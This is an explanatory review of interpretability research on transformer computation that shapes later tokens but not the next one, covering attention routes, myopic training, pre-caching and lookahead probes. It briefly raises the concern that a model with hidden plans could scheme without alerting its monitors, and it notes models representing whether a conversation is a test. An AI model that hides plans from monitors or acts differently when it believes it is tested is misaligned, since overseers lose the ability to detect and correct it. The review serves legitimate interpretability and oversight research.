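# Can interpretability reach computation that shapes later behaviour but not the next output?

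## How can a model's computation affect later words but not the next one?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it, whereas ordinary testing looks only at inputs and outputs. For language models, the networks behind chatbots, many such explanations cover a single step, identifying which internal parts of the model produced the next word from the text so far. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) consider this framework too fine-grained for models that go on to read their own output over thousands of words.

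In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model can predict "is" after "Texas" without knowing any geography, but it may already have retrieved Austin by then. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use this example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They point out that a model may have a representation of Austin at "Texas" whose removal stops it from writing "Austin" later, but that this representation is unlikely to help produce "is". A correct and complete explanation of "is" would therefore leave Austin out. An explanation of the next word could leave out a plan in the same way, and Hanna and Ameisen mention the worry that a model with unwritten plans could scheme without alerting its monitors.

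### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word counts as one token, the Texas sentence has six, and each token's place in the text is its position. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this design in detail. At each position, the model starts with a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token there. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running sum at a position is called the residual stream.

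Every position goes through the same layers with the same weights. It helps to picture a grid, with positions running left to right and layers running bottom to top, so that each position has its own column. Write $h_i^\ell$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $L$ for the last layer. At the top of the column a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary:

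$$o_i = W_U h_i^L$$

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts a new column.

Attention is the only operation that combines information from different positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and a head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions. The better a key matches, the more weight its position gets, and the head adds the weighted sum of the values to the current residual stream. Later positions never affect earlier ones, so the keys and values at "Texas" are final once the model has computed them. The model stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token (*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026). The cache doesn't change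 any results, but it keeps what the model computed at "Texas" available for the rest of the text, long after the model has produced "is".

### Three routes out of a position

Suppose a middle layer writes a representation of Austin into the residual stream at the token "Texas". That representation can affect the text in three ways.

- The column route: the layers above it at "Texas" read it, and it changes the logits for the next token. No other route reaches the next token.
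- The attention route: at "is" and at every later position, heads in higher layers read keys and values computed from it.
- The token route: a change in the logits at "Texas" changes which token the model writes, and that token enters the bottom of the next column as ordinary input.

A delayed effect is an effect on outputs after the next one, so it has to travel by attention or by the written token. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write these two channels as

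$$h_i^{\ell} \to h_j^{\ell+1} \;\; (i \le j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_i^L \to p_i \to x_{i+1} \to h_{i+1}^0$$

where $p_i$ is the probability distribution at position $i$ and $x_{i+1}$ the token that the model picks from it. The superscripts carry the important part. Attention moves information to the right and upwards, never down. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe a cached state as frozen at its depth: only layers above the one that produced it can read it. In a model of forty layers, an Austin representation that first appears after layer 30 is available to ten layers at later positions, and the lower thirty have to manage without it.

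This can cause errors on questions that take two steps of recall, because a model may complete the first step in such a late layer that too few layers remain for the second. Tirosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which feeding that late result back into a lower layer corrected up to 66% of such errors.

The final layer's output at "Texas" has no layer above it, so no attention head takes it as input and the cache holds nothing computed from it. It is used only to produce the logits, so it can influence later positions only through the token the model writes. Tirosh and colleagues point out that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. If two different final vectors both lead the model to write "is", the difference between them can't affect later positions. The vector that enters the final layer can still affect them directly, because the final layer's heads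 at later positions read keys and values made from it. A stored plan would therefore have to be in activations computed before the final layer's output.

The restriction comes from the standard transformer design, and engineers can remove it. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer models to track the result of a chain of permutations of five objects. An ordinary transformer solved chains of up to six steps but was at chance from twelve steps on, even with eight times the basic training. A model of the same depth that passed its whole output distribution forward along with each token solved every length in the training range, up to 16 steps. Wang and colleagues feed the top-layer vector itself back into the next column, in models of a billion parameters. In such models, later columns can use the final layer's output, so the rule above fails. It still holds for the standard transformer, which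 the rest of the argument assumes.

### Two meanings of "no direct path to the output"

People use this phrase for two quite different situations, and mixing them up causes trouble.

In some cases, a component affects the next token through later layers. A head at "Texas" writes something that has no useful direct effect through the unembedding, but an MLP in a later layer at the same position reads it and raises the score of "is", so the head still affects the next token. In other cases, the state at "Texas" has no effect on the prediction of "is" and acts only at later positions, as the Austin representation would.

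In causal analysis, the total effect of a component on a target is how much the target changes when a researcher alters the component and lets everything downstream react. The direct effect is the part of that change that passes through no other component, and the indirect effect is the rest. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) matches the direct and total effects to two common measurements. Multiplying a component's output by the unembedding gives its direct effect on the logits at that position. Ablating a component means replacing its output with zeros or with its value from unrelated text, and rerunning the layers above after the ablation gives the total effect. The logit lens applies the unembedding to a residual stream partway up the stack, so it measures direct effects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states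 that it cannot measure indirect effects.

The head that works through an MLP has a near-zero direct effect on "is", but its total effect is not near zero. For the Austin representation, even the total effect on "is" may be near zero. In that case, refining the measurement at "Texas" won't help, and the researcher has to measure the effect on a later token. Strictly speaking, an earlier state has no direct effect on later logits, because it can reach them only through an attention head. Ferrando and colleagues describe a useful looser version of direct effect, which follows one earlier vector through a single head and then straight to the logits.

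The literature does not use "total effect" and "indirect effect" consistently. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the indirect effect as the change in output when a researcher alters an intermediate component. McGrath and colleagues use the same experiment to measure the total effect. The names differ because Mueller and colleagues trace the effect from the input, which makes the component an intermediary, while McGrath and colleagues start from the component.

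If the Austin vector $v$ stays in the residual stream through the last layer, it shifts the logits by roughly $W_U v$. Because $W_U$ has many more rows than columns, it rarely maps a direction exactly to zero, so $v$ will usually change the next-token probabilities a little unless higher layers remove it. In practice, a researcher can show that this change is too small to matter, or too small to change which token is most likely.

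A null result from an ablation can also mislead, because later layers may compensate for what was removed. In a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer often led a later one to increase its own contribution, and that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, put the compensation at about 70% of the lost contribution.

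*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) distinguishes between information that affects the next token and information that is useful for predicting it. It calls information useless for the next token if some optimal predictor of that token does without it. Information about Austin at "Texas" meets this definition, or nearly does. But a real model is not an optimal predictor, and information it does not need for predicting "is" may still affect the logits. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) proposes pre-caching as one explanation for why training would produce such information.

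### Fixed text and free generation

To see a delayed effect, a researcher has to look beyond the next word. They can score the altered model on the original text or let it write its own continuation. The choice matters when the Texas sentence continues in a way that depends on the city, as in "The capital of Texas is Austin, on the Colorado River".

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher ablates the Austin representation at "Texas" and records the probability of each word of the original sentence. In the free run, the model always writes its most probable token. The numbers below are invented.

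| Word scored | Probability, intact model | Change after ablation, text fixed | Change after ablation, model writes freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Austin | 0.95 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| on | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| the | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colorado | 0.80 | −0.02 | −0.75 |
| River | 0.97 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

The probability of "is" doesn't change, so a method that explains only the next token would find nothing. The probability of "Austin" falls to 0.30, and the drop is the same in both runs because the text up to that point is the same. The whole drop came through attention, as heads at "is" found no information about Austin at "Texas". The probability doesn't fall to zero because the model can still do a new lookup of the capital at "is", using the words "capital" and "Texas".

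The two runs diverge at "Colorado". In the fixed run, the text contains "Austin", and the model can infer the river from it. In the free run, the ablated model has written "Houston", and the sentence is now on course to mention the Gulf.

When the text is fixed, computation at one position can't affect later positions by changing which words are generated. Any change at a later position must then have come through attention, possibly in several steps, with "is" attending to "Texas" and later words attending to "is". In free generation, the effect can come through both attention and the generated words. The changed words account for the difference between the runs, which is 0.73 for "Colorado".

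That division is not exact. Suppose the researcher also gives the intact model the text with "Houston" swapped in, and "Colorado" falls by 0.70, because the stored Austin still helps slightly. The separate changes, 0.02 and 0.70, add up to 0.72 rather than 0.75. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) notes that direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to sum to the total only under further assumptions, such as linearity, although the sum held approximately for the most important heads in a small model, GPT-2.

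Researchers also have a more practical reason to fix the text, which is that the randomness of sampling can hide the effect of an intervention. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore scores each intervention on a set answer, a practice known as teacher forcing.

The two measurements can differ widely in a real model. Bogdan and colleagues used both on 20 chains of reasoning about maths problems from a 14-billion-parameter model. For free generation, they resampled the rest of the reasoning 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it. For fixed text, they blocked all attention to the sentence from later tokens and measured the change in the logits. The scores correlated at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, given the noise and the different things that the methods measure, but it is still far too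 weak for a researcher to substitute one measurement for the other.

They also say that blocking attention targets the direct effect of one sentence on another, but the effect it measures is partly indirect. The sentences in between cannot attend to the blocked sentence either, so their stored states change, and later sentences attend to those states. Both methods remove a whole sentence, including its words, so they cannot isolate what a hidden state contributes beyond the words above it.

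Better evidence on that point comes from steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations (its internal values) to push it towards a concept or behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted a word into a model's reply. By default, the model called the word an accident. When they added a vector for the word's concept to the activations before the word, the model claimed the word was intentional. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, adding the vector after the word did not reduce how often the model called it an accident. The text before the model's response was the same with and without the vector, so the effect must have passed through attention rather than the tokens.

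*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the stored keys and values once, at one position, after the model has read the prompt, and this changes the later text. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) has a mode that alters hidden states only during the prompt and relies on the cache to carry the change forward. These experiments show that attention alone can carry such influence. But the researchers supplied the vectors, so the experiments don't show what a model stores in the cache without intervention.

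### Looking for what the model itself has stored

The simplest way to find that out is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict "Austin" from the residual stream at "Texas", the information is there. But Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, so this doesn't show that the model ever uses the information.

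Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. In the method Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second, similar prompt while overwriting chosen activations with the saved ones, and checks how the output changes. To test for delayed effects, the two prompts should lead to the same next word but different later words. For example, "The capital of Oregon" and "The capital of Texas" both lead to "is", followed by "Salem" for Oregon and "Austin" for Texas. If the saved activations from "Oregon" make the model finish the Texas sentence with "Salem", something at the patched position affects the later word.

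In an early layer, though, the patch may carry only the information that the state is Oregon, and the model then looks up the capital at "is". If the model keeps two copies of the answer and either is enough, overwriting one with Salem may change nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with a toy circuit in which either of two parts is enough.

Separating "Austin" from "Texas" requires a smaller unit than all the activations at one position. Researchers use features, which are directions or learned units in activation space that each represent one concept, though there is no agreed definition. The most popular way to find features is to train a second network to rewrite activations as a combination of many candidate directions, with only a few active at once. A researcher who had found a feature for Austin could switch it off at the "Texas" position and leave the representation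 of Texas in place, which is the ablation assumed in the invented table.

A state capital is a convenient test case, but the question matters because of three other kinds of content. In planning, a word or idea still to come, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, already influences what the model writes. In goal-tracking, the model retains an aim or instruction through text that does not yet call for it, as when a user has asked for a summary at the end of a long answer. In situational modelling, the model represents its circumstances, such as who is asking, what they already know, and whether the conversation is a test. A researcher studying a planned rhyme knows where to measure because the rhyme should appear at a definite place. A goal or a belief about the situation may affect the output at any later position, or at none if nothing calls for it.

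## Why would training on the next token produce computation for later tokens?

Training scores a language model on the probability it gives to each token in a text, and the computation at one token feeds into the predictions of all the tokens that follow. Training can therefore produce a representation of Austin at "Texas" that doesn't help predict the next token, "is", but does help predict a later one.

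### How a later error reaches an earlier position

In training, the model reads existing text and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens at every position. Its loss at position $i$ is $\ell_i = -\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_{\le i})$, which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights by a small amount to lower the loss.

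When the training text contains "Texas is Austin", the model predicts "Austin" at the position of "is". Attention heads there read keys and values from "Texas", so the loss for "Austin" depends on what the model computed at "Texas", and the gradient passes back through attention to that computation. If a stronger representation of Austin at "Texas" would have made "Austin" more probable, the update strengthens it. The gradient can reach "Texas" only through attention, because the training text is fixed and the model's prediction at "Texas" doesn't change the later inputs. No head reads the final layer's output at "Texas", so that output gets a gradient only from the prediction of "is".

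All positions share one set of weights $\theta$, but for bookkeeping one can pretend that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, use this device to split the gradient for a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big[\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{state}}\Big]$$

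The prediction term comes from a position's effect on its own next token. The state term comes from its effect, through keys and values, on the losses at all later positions. Ordinary next-token training therefore pushes the computation at "Texas" towards whatever helps with later predictions. The equation doesn't determine whether this differs from the computation that helps predict "is".

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

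*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, by Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine, gives two possible answers. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help at later ones, even if it is irrelevant to the next token or makes that prediction slightly worse. Under the breadcrumbs account, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be the most useful later, and later positions reuse them. Retrieving Austin at "Texas" would be pre-caching. Recognising "Texas" as a singular noun would be a breadcrumb, because it helps predict "is" and may still help several words later.

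To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues removed the state term. In myopic training, later positions still attend to earlier ones, but the gradient stops at the earlier hidden states. A later position can learn to read what an earlier one computed, but it can't influence what the earlier one computes. Formally, weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\underbrace{\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta}_{\text{earlier positions}}, \theta)$$

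A model is myopic if no other weights would predict the next token better with the computation at earlier positions held fixed. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. A gap near zero means breadcrumbs are enough. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the state term converges to myopic weights, though the proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

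They first built a task that should require pre-caching. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The model has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

A two-layer transformer can compute $\sin(10x_n)$ in its first layer at position $n$, even though this value is useless for $y_n$. The second layer at later positions can then add up the ten stored sines. Without them, the second layer would have to compute all ten sines at once from the raw numbers, which is much harder for a small network.

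Ordinary training produced a model that stores sines for later use. At $p = 0.3$, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. A linear probe could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the residual stream after the first layer. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation. At $p = 0.01$, roughly 90% of the stored sines are never used, yet the ordinary model's error was still far lower, at 0.096 compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

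The difference was much smaller for language. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40. A version that could use no information from earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text and fell behind as the text went on, as one would expect if it did less at each position to prepare for later tokens and then lacked that information when it reached them.

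A small gap shows that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but a particular model may still do some. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained a model only to predict the next token, using earlier states taken from the finished ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. They call this improvement the local myopia bonus. It estimates how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model gives up for the sake of later positions, which is very little in GPT-2.

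The gap grew with model size across the Pythia family, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at the top of that range. Their 10 million training passages were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so they continued training from ordinary checkpoints. The myopic versions began with whatever pre-caching the checkpoints already had, then lost the training signal that maintained it. Myopic training from the start might give a different gap. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, too short to show preparation for something hundreds of words away.

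### Features that the next token does not need

The myopia gap is a single number for a whole model. Rofin and colleagues look at individual features and identify another way in which useless ones can arise. They pick one residual stream vector, at one layer and position, and divide the gradient into three components:

- The direct component passes through that vector to the loss on the next token.
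- The pre-cached component passes through it to losses at later positions.
- The shared component does not pass through it at all.

The shared component matters because every position uses the same weights. Suppose a model learns to recall capitals because in many texts a capital is the next token. The same weights run at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", and they may retrieve Austin there even if training never rewarded this at such a position. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. They use "pre-cached" a little more broadly than it was used before, to cover any training signal from later losses that passes through the chosen vector, including signal for features that also help predict the next token.

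Experiments on two toy tasks tested the idea. In Majority, ten random tokens come first, and the continuation repeats the most frequent of them. Tracking which token is most frequent can't help predict the random tokens, only the continuation. In Conditioned Majority, the continuation repeats the token that most often followed "A", so it helps to mark each token that comes right after an "A". Some models had myopic training, some had separate weights for the two halves of the text (which removes circuit sharing), some had both, and some had neither.

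Probes read the useless features least reliably in models with both restrictions, and removing either restriction made the probes more reliable. Almost all the models solved Majority. In Conditioned Majority, myopic models averaged 76% on the first token of the continuation, while the others averaged 99% or more. Conditioned Majority needs one attention layer to mark the tokens after "A" and a second to find those marks, and without a gradient from later positions, nothing trains the first layer to make them.

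A more realistic test is OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and the model predicts which moves are legal. Earlier researchers had found a representation of the board inside such models, but others found it fragile, especially across boards with the same legal moves. Rofin and colleagues call an occupied square useful if flipping its disc to the other colour would change the set of legal next moves. Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones, and the difference grew in deeper layers.

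To find out why, they trained a model, fitted the probes and then repeated the training run exactly. On the second run, they added up how far each gradient component moved the model towards its final representation of the squares. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these totals, and a positive number means the component moved the model towards that representation.

| Gradient component | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
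|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, circuit sharing seems to have made the largest contribution, pre-caching made a small one, and the direct component made no clear contribution. So finding a feature that the next token doesn't need is weak evidence that training put it there for later use. The feature may exist because the same weights are useful elsewhere. These estimates are rough because they come from a single training run, 16 central squares and every fourth move, and the results varied considerably from one position to another.

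The same group trained four-layer models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53, a gap over six times the one in GPT-2. The different data, the much smaller models and the way the gradient was blocked may each explain some of that. Wu and colleagues block the gradient at the hidden states, so the weights that turn a state into keys and values still learn from later losses. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it after the keys and values, which would also make a myopic model worse at reading breadcrumbs. Probes found parts of speech about equally well in both kinds of model, so grammar hardly depended on pre-caching. The exception among the features the group tested was how far into the story a token came, which depended more on the pre-cached component than on the direct one in the middle two layers.

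Retraining a large model to trace its gradients is too expensive, so for Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues ablated features in the finished network. For each feature they computed

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

where $i$ is the position of the ablation and $d_j$ measures how much the ablation changed the model's prediction of token $j$. The text was fixed, so the later changes must have come through attention. They prove that $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only near the final weights, so it can't recover the whole history of a feature.

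Across 14,565 features, $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. A feature for the article "An" was near the bottom, and features for class definitions, control flow and colons were near the top. Features related to code, maths or text structure were more common at both extremes. Rofin and colleagues had already dropped features whose removal changed little overall, so a very high $Q$ suggests a substantial effect on later tokens and almost none on the next. But $Q$ is an average of ratios, so it can be inflated by a few texts in which removing the feature barely affects the next token.

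Features with a high $Q$ were, if anything, less useful than others for predicting words up to five tokens ahead with a linear map. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that such predictions rely on breadcrumbs. It is weaker evidence against pre-caching in general, because a feature can be useful for later text without identifying any particular word, as one that marks an open bracket might be.

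### Giving the two jobs separate places

If a single vector has to serve both the next token and later ones, the two uses may interfere with each other. Monea and colleagues tested this by giving each use its own column. Their model inserts a learned extra token after every ordinary one. The ordinary token's column builds the state that all later positions can read. The extra token's column makes the prediction, and the model discards that column's keys and values after 64 tokens. Both columns use the same weights, so the parameter count hardly changes.

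An extra column also adds computation, so the comparison needs two controls. One takes the same extra step but uses the extra token's column both to make the prediction and to hold the lasting state. The other permanently keeps the keys and values of both columns, which doubles the memory. All the models in the table trained on 20 billion tokens, and the table's last three columns show the change in loss relative to the ordinary model.

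| Parameters | Loss of ordinary model | Separate columns | Extra step without separation | Double memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53M | 3.107 | −0.042 | −0.021 | −0.034 |
| 131M | 2.858 | −0.048 | −0.029 | −0.030 |
| 379M | 2.648 | −0.058 | −0.037 | −0.038 |
| 831M | 2.537 | −0.067 | −0.045 | −0.042 |
| 1.678B | 2.458 | −0.068 | −0.048 | −0.047 |

Separated models did best at every size. Monea and colleagues emphasise that the lead over the ordinary model widens with scale, but the lead over the extra-step control stays at about 0.02. The widening therefore seems to come from the additional computation, and the gain from separation itself is small and roughly constant over this range. The main results are from single runs, though a check with three random seeds at 131 million parameters confirmed the advantage over the ordinary model and both controls. Because the extra column nearly doubles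 the training computation in the larger models, Monea and colleagues also compared models at equal compute. Ordinary models did better on small budgets, and separated models led by 0.020 on the largest.

They also measured gradients and found that the two roles had become more separate, as intended. In the separated model, losses up to 512 tokens ahead influenced the ordinary token's column more strongly, relative to the current loss, than in a standard transformer. The reverse was true for the prediction column.

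These results imply that an ordinary model predicts less well because it uses one vector both to predict the next token and to supply information to later positions. The difference is about as large as the 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, although the two experiments differ too much for the match to mean a great deal. The results don't imply that ordinary models contain plans, since later positions might just need something like a clean record of the current token, without a guess about the next one mixed in. The benefit of a second column also doesn't show how much the model stored when it had only one, because a model that pre-cached very little for lack of room could gain as much as one that pre-cached a lot.

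### When training discourages looking ahead

The state term can also fade during training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, attribute this to teacher forcing, in which the model sees the correct beginning of an answer while it learns to produce the rest.

Bachmann and Nagarajan use the example of a graph in which several paths lead outwards from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write out the nodes from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is difficult, because choosing the right path requires tracing it back from the goal. Each later node is easy if the model can see the one before it, since it only has to look up the next connection. They call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding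 to cues from its trainer.

Once the model has learned the lookup, the losses on the later nodes are close to zero, and so are their gradients. The model then has to learn to compute the whole path almost entirely from the loss on the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that this takes time on the order of $|C|^l$ if tracing the path takes $l$ operations, each chosen from $|C|$ candidates, and a single wrong one makes the answer useless. The proof's assumptions amount to trying the combinations blindly.

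In their experiments, models trained on 200,000 graphs chose the right path about as often as random guessing would. When given a random first node, nearly all the models followed the path from that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The architecture was not the cause, since models learned the task when they had to write the path backwards and, on some easier graphs, when dummy tokens hid the correct answer during training.

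The sine task and the path task give opposite results because they differ in what a later position can easily compute for itself. In the sine task, a later position can't replace the stored values, so training produces them. In the path task, it can use a lookup instead. The Texas sentence is closer to the path task, at least when "is" has enough layers left to look up the capital again. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect a similar problem in stories, where an author must decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it, but they have not tested this.

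Later work narrows the claim. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the path task a textbook adversarial example for next-token learning. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) replaces it with a binary tree, in which the previous node is no longer enough to predict the next. Next-token training, stuck at 50% on a graph with two paths, began to learn to plan on the trees, although training on several future tokens at once still did better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token, which solved the original path task almost perfectly. The shortcut seems to cause most of the failure, and training on a target beyond the next token can correct it.

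Some planning doesn't need the state term, because the correct probability of a word depends on how the text could continue. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Blondel and colleagues that next-token training is in effect training on whole sequences. For example, "an" is a good prediction only if a suitable word comes after it, so representing "accountant" can lower the loss on "an" itself. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models handle such cases more reliably. Explaining the next-token prediction can in principle reveal a plan of this kind, but not one that only the state term had trained.

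Reinforcement learning, which developers often use after next-token training, might strengthen the incentive to look ahead. The model writes its own answer, and a reward for the complete answer raises or lowers the probability of every token in it. In a path-finding task, no one supplies the correct first node, and the update to the model's first choice depends on whether the whole path succeeds. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can improve planning. In its analysis, the loss for supervised training on paths doesn't constrain the model's choice when the combination of current node and target is missing from the data.

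Results on the path task are less encouraging. *Q♯* (2025) started with models that had already learned the shortcut and applied several standard methods, including the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing or fell below it, probably because the shortcut is hard for a transformer to unlearn. Both studies measured the quality of finished answers, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning makes a model store more information for later use. Measuring $Q$ for the same features before and after reinforcement learning could test this.

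## What can probes for future tokens establish?

Training on the next token can lead a model to store information for later positions, but that doesn't show whether a particular model has stored Austin at "Texas". The easiest way to check is with a lookahead probe, which uses activations the model has already computed to predict text it has not yet written. Such probes often succeed, but their success is harder to interpret, because many things besides a plan can make future text predictable.

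### Building a lookahead probe

A researcher picks a source, which is the residual stream $h_i^\ell$ at one position and layer, and a target, which is the token $k$ places later. With $k = 1$ the target is just the next token, so lookahead starts at $k = 2$. The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat p(x_{i+k}) = \mathrm{softmax}(A\,h_i^\ell + b)$$

The researcher runs the model over many texts, saves the source vector and the later token each time, and adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the probe gives the later tokens high probability. The language model's weights do not change. Each layer and each $k$ usually gets its own probe, which is scored on texts it did not train on.

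A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because commas and "the" are so common that a guesser with no access to the model will often be right. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on general text and counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it overlapped with a baseline that used only token frequencies, at every layer of all three models. A stricter baseline predicts from all the text up to the source position, without using the activations. Repeating the measurement at another position in the same text also helps, because it can show whether the signal is specific to the position under study.

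The early reference point for this work is *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which studies GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters. For example, the model continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the paper tests whether "York" can already be predicted from the model's state at "in". Linear probes at layer 14 of 28, trained on 100,000 positions, correctly predicted the token two places ahead about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of adjacent token pairs.

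Their best method reached more than 48% by copying the state at "in" into a separate run of GPT-J, whose prompt consisted of ten learned vectors optimised to bring out the original continuation. Unlike with an ordinary probe, GPT-J's upper layers then did much of the decoding. The separate run also received the token in between, so it already had "New" as input when it had to produce "York". Counts of token pairs are a weak baseline for a large model with that hint. A better control would be the same run with an unrelated state copied in.

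The test also used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy two tokens ahead ranged from 26% where the model was least confident of its next token to 95% where it was most confident.

Pal and colleagues found that later tokens were easiest to recover from the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to recover from the last. The method partly guarantees this pattern, because a state copied in at the last layer can't affect later positions, and one copied in slightly lower has few layers left to act through. The pattern is therefore not clear evidence that the model stores information for later use.

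### Traits of a whole response

Individual tokens are a narrow target, and a model might settle the general shape of an answer without settling its words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, therefore probed the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, for six traits of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal a story would introduce
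- which option the model would choose after explaining itself
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether it would take the factually right side on a given statement

For each prompt, Dong and colleagues saved the model's activations, let it write its most probable response and recorded the response's trait. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer, trained on 60% of the data, with 20% used for validation and 20% for testing. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probes beat a random baseline on all six traits, and still did on a different dataset for the same task. Dong and colleagues call this strong evidence that models plan part of their response as soon as they have processed the prompt, but leave open whether the representations influence what the model writes.

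They also applied the probes for the animal and for correctness partway through responses. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose towards the end. They suggest that the model outlines the response, then works locally, then finalises it. But the dip could also arise because the probes were trained at the end of prompts, and the same information may take a different form in the middle of a sentence.

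Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. They used the openings of 1,000 children's stories and kept the cases with the four most common animals. Their probe did about as well as the original on Llama-3-8B, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly all layers. Then they paired prompts that led to different animals and copied the activations at the last token of one prompt into the other, at every layer. If the probe had found the model's choice of animal, the animal from the first prompt should have appeared in the second prompt's story. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

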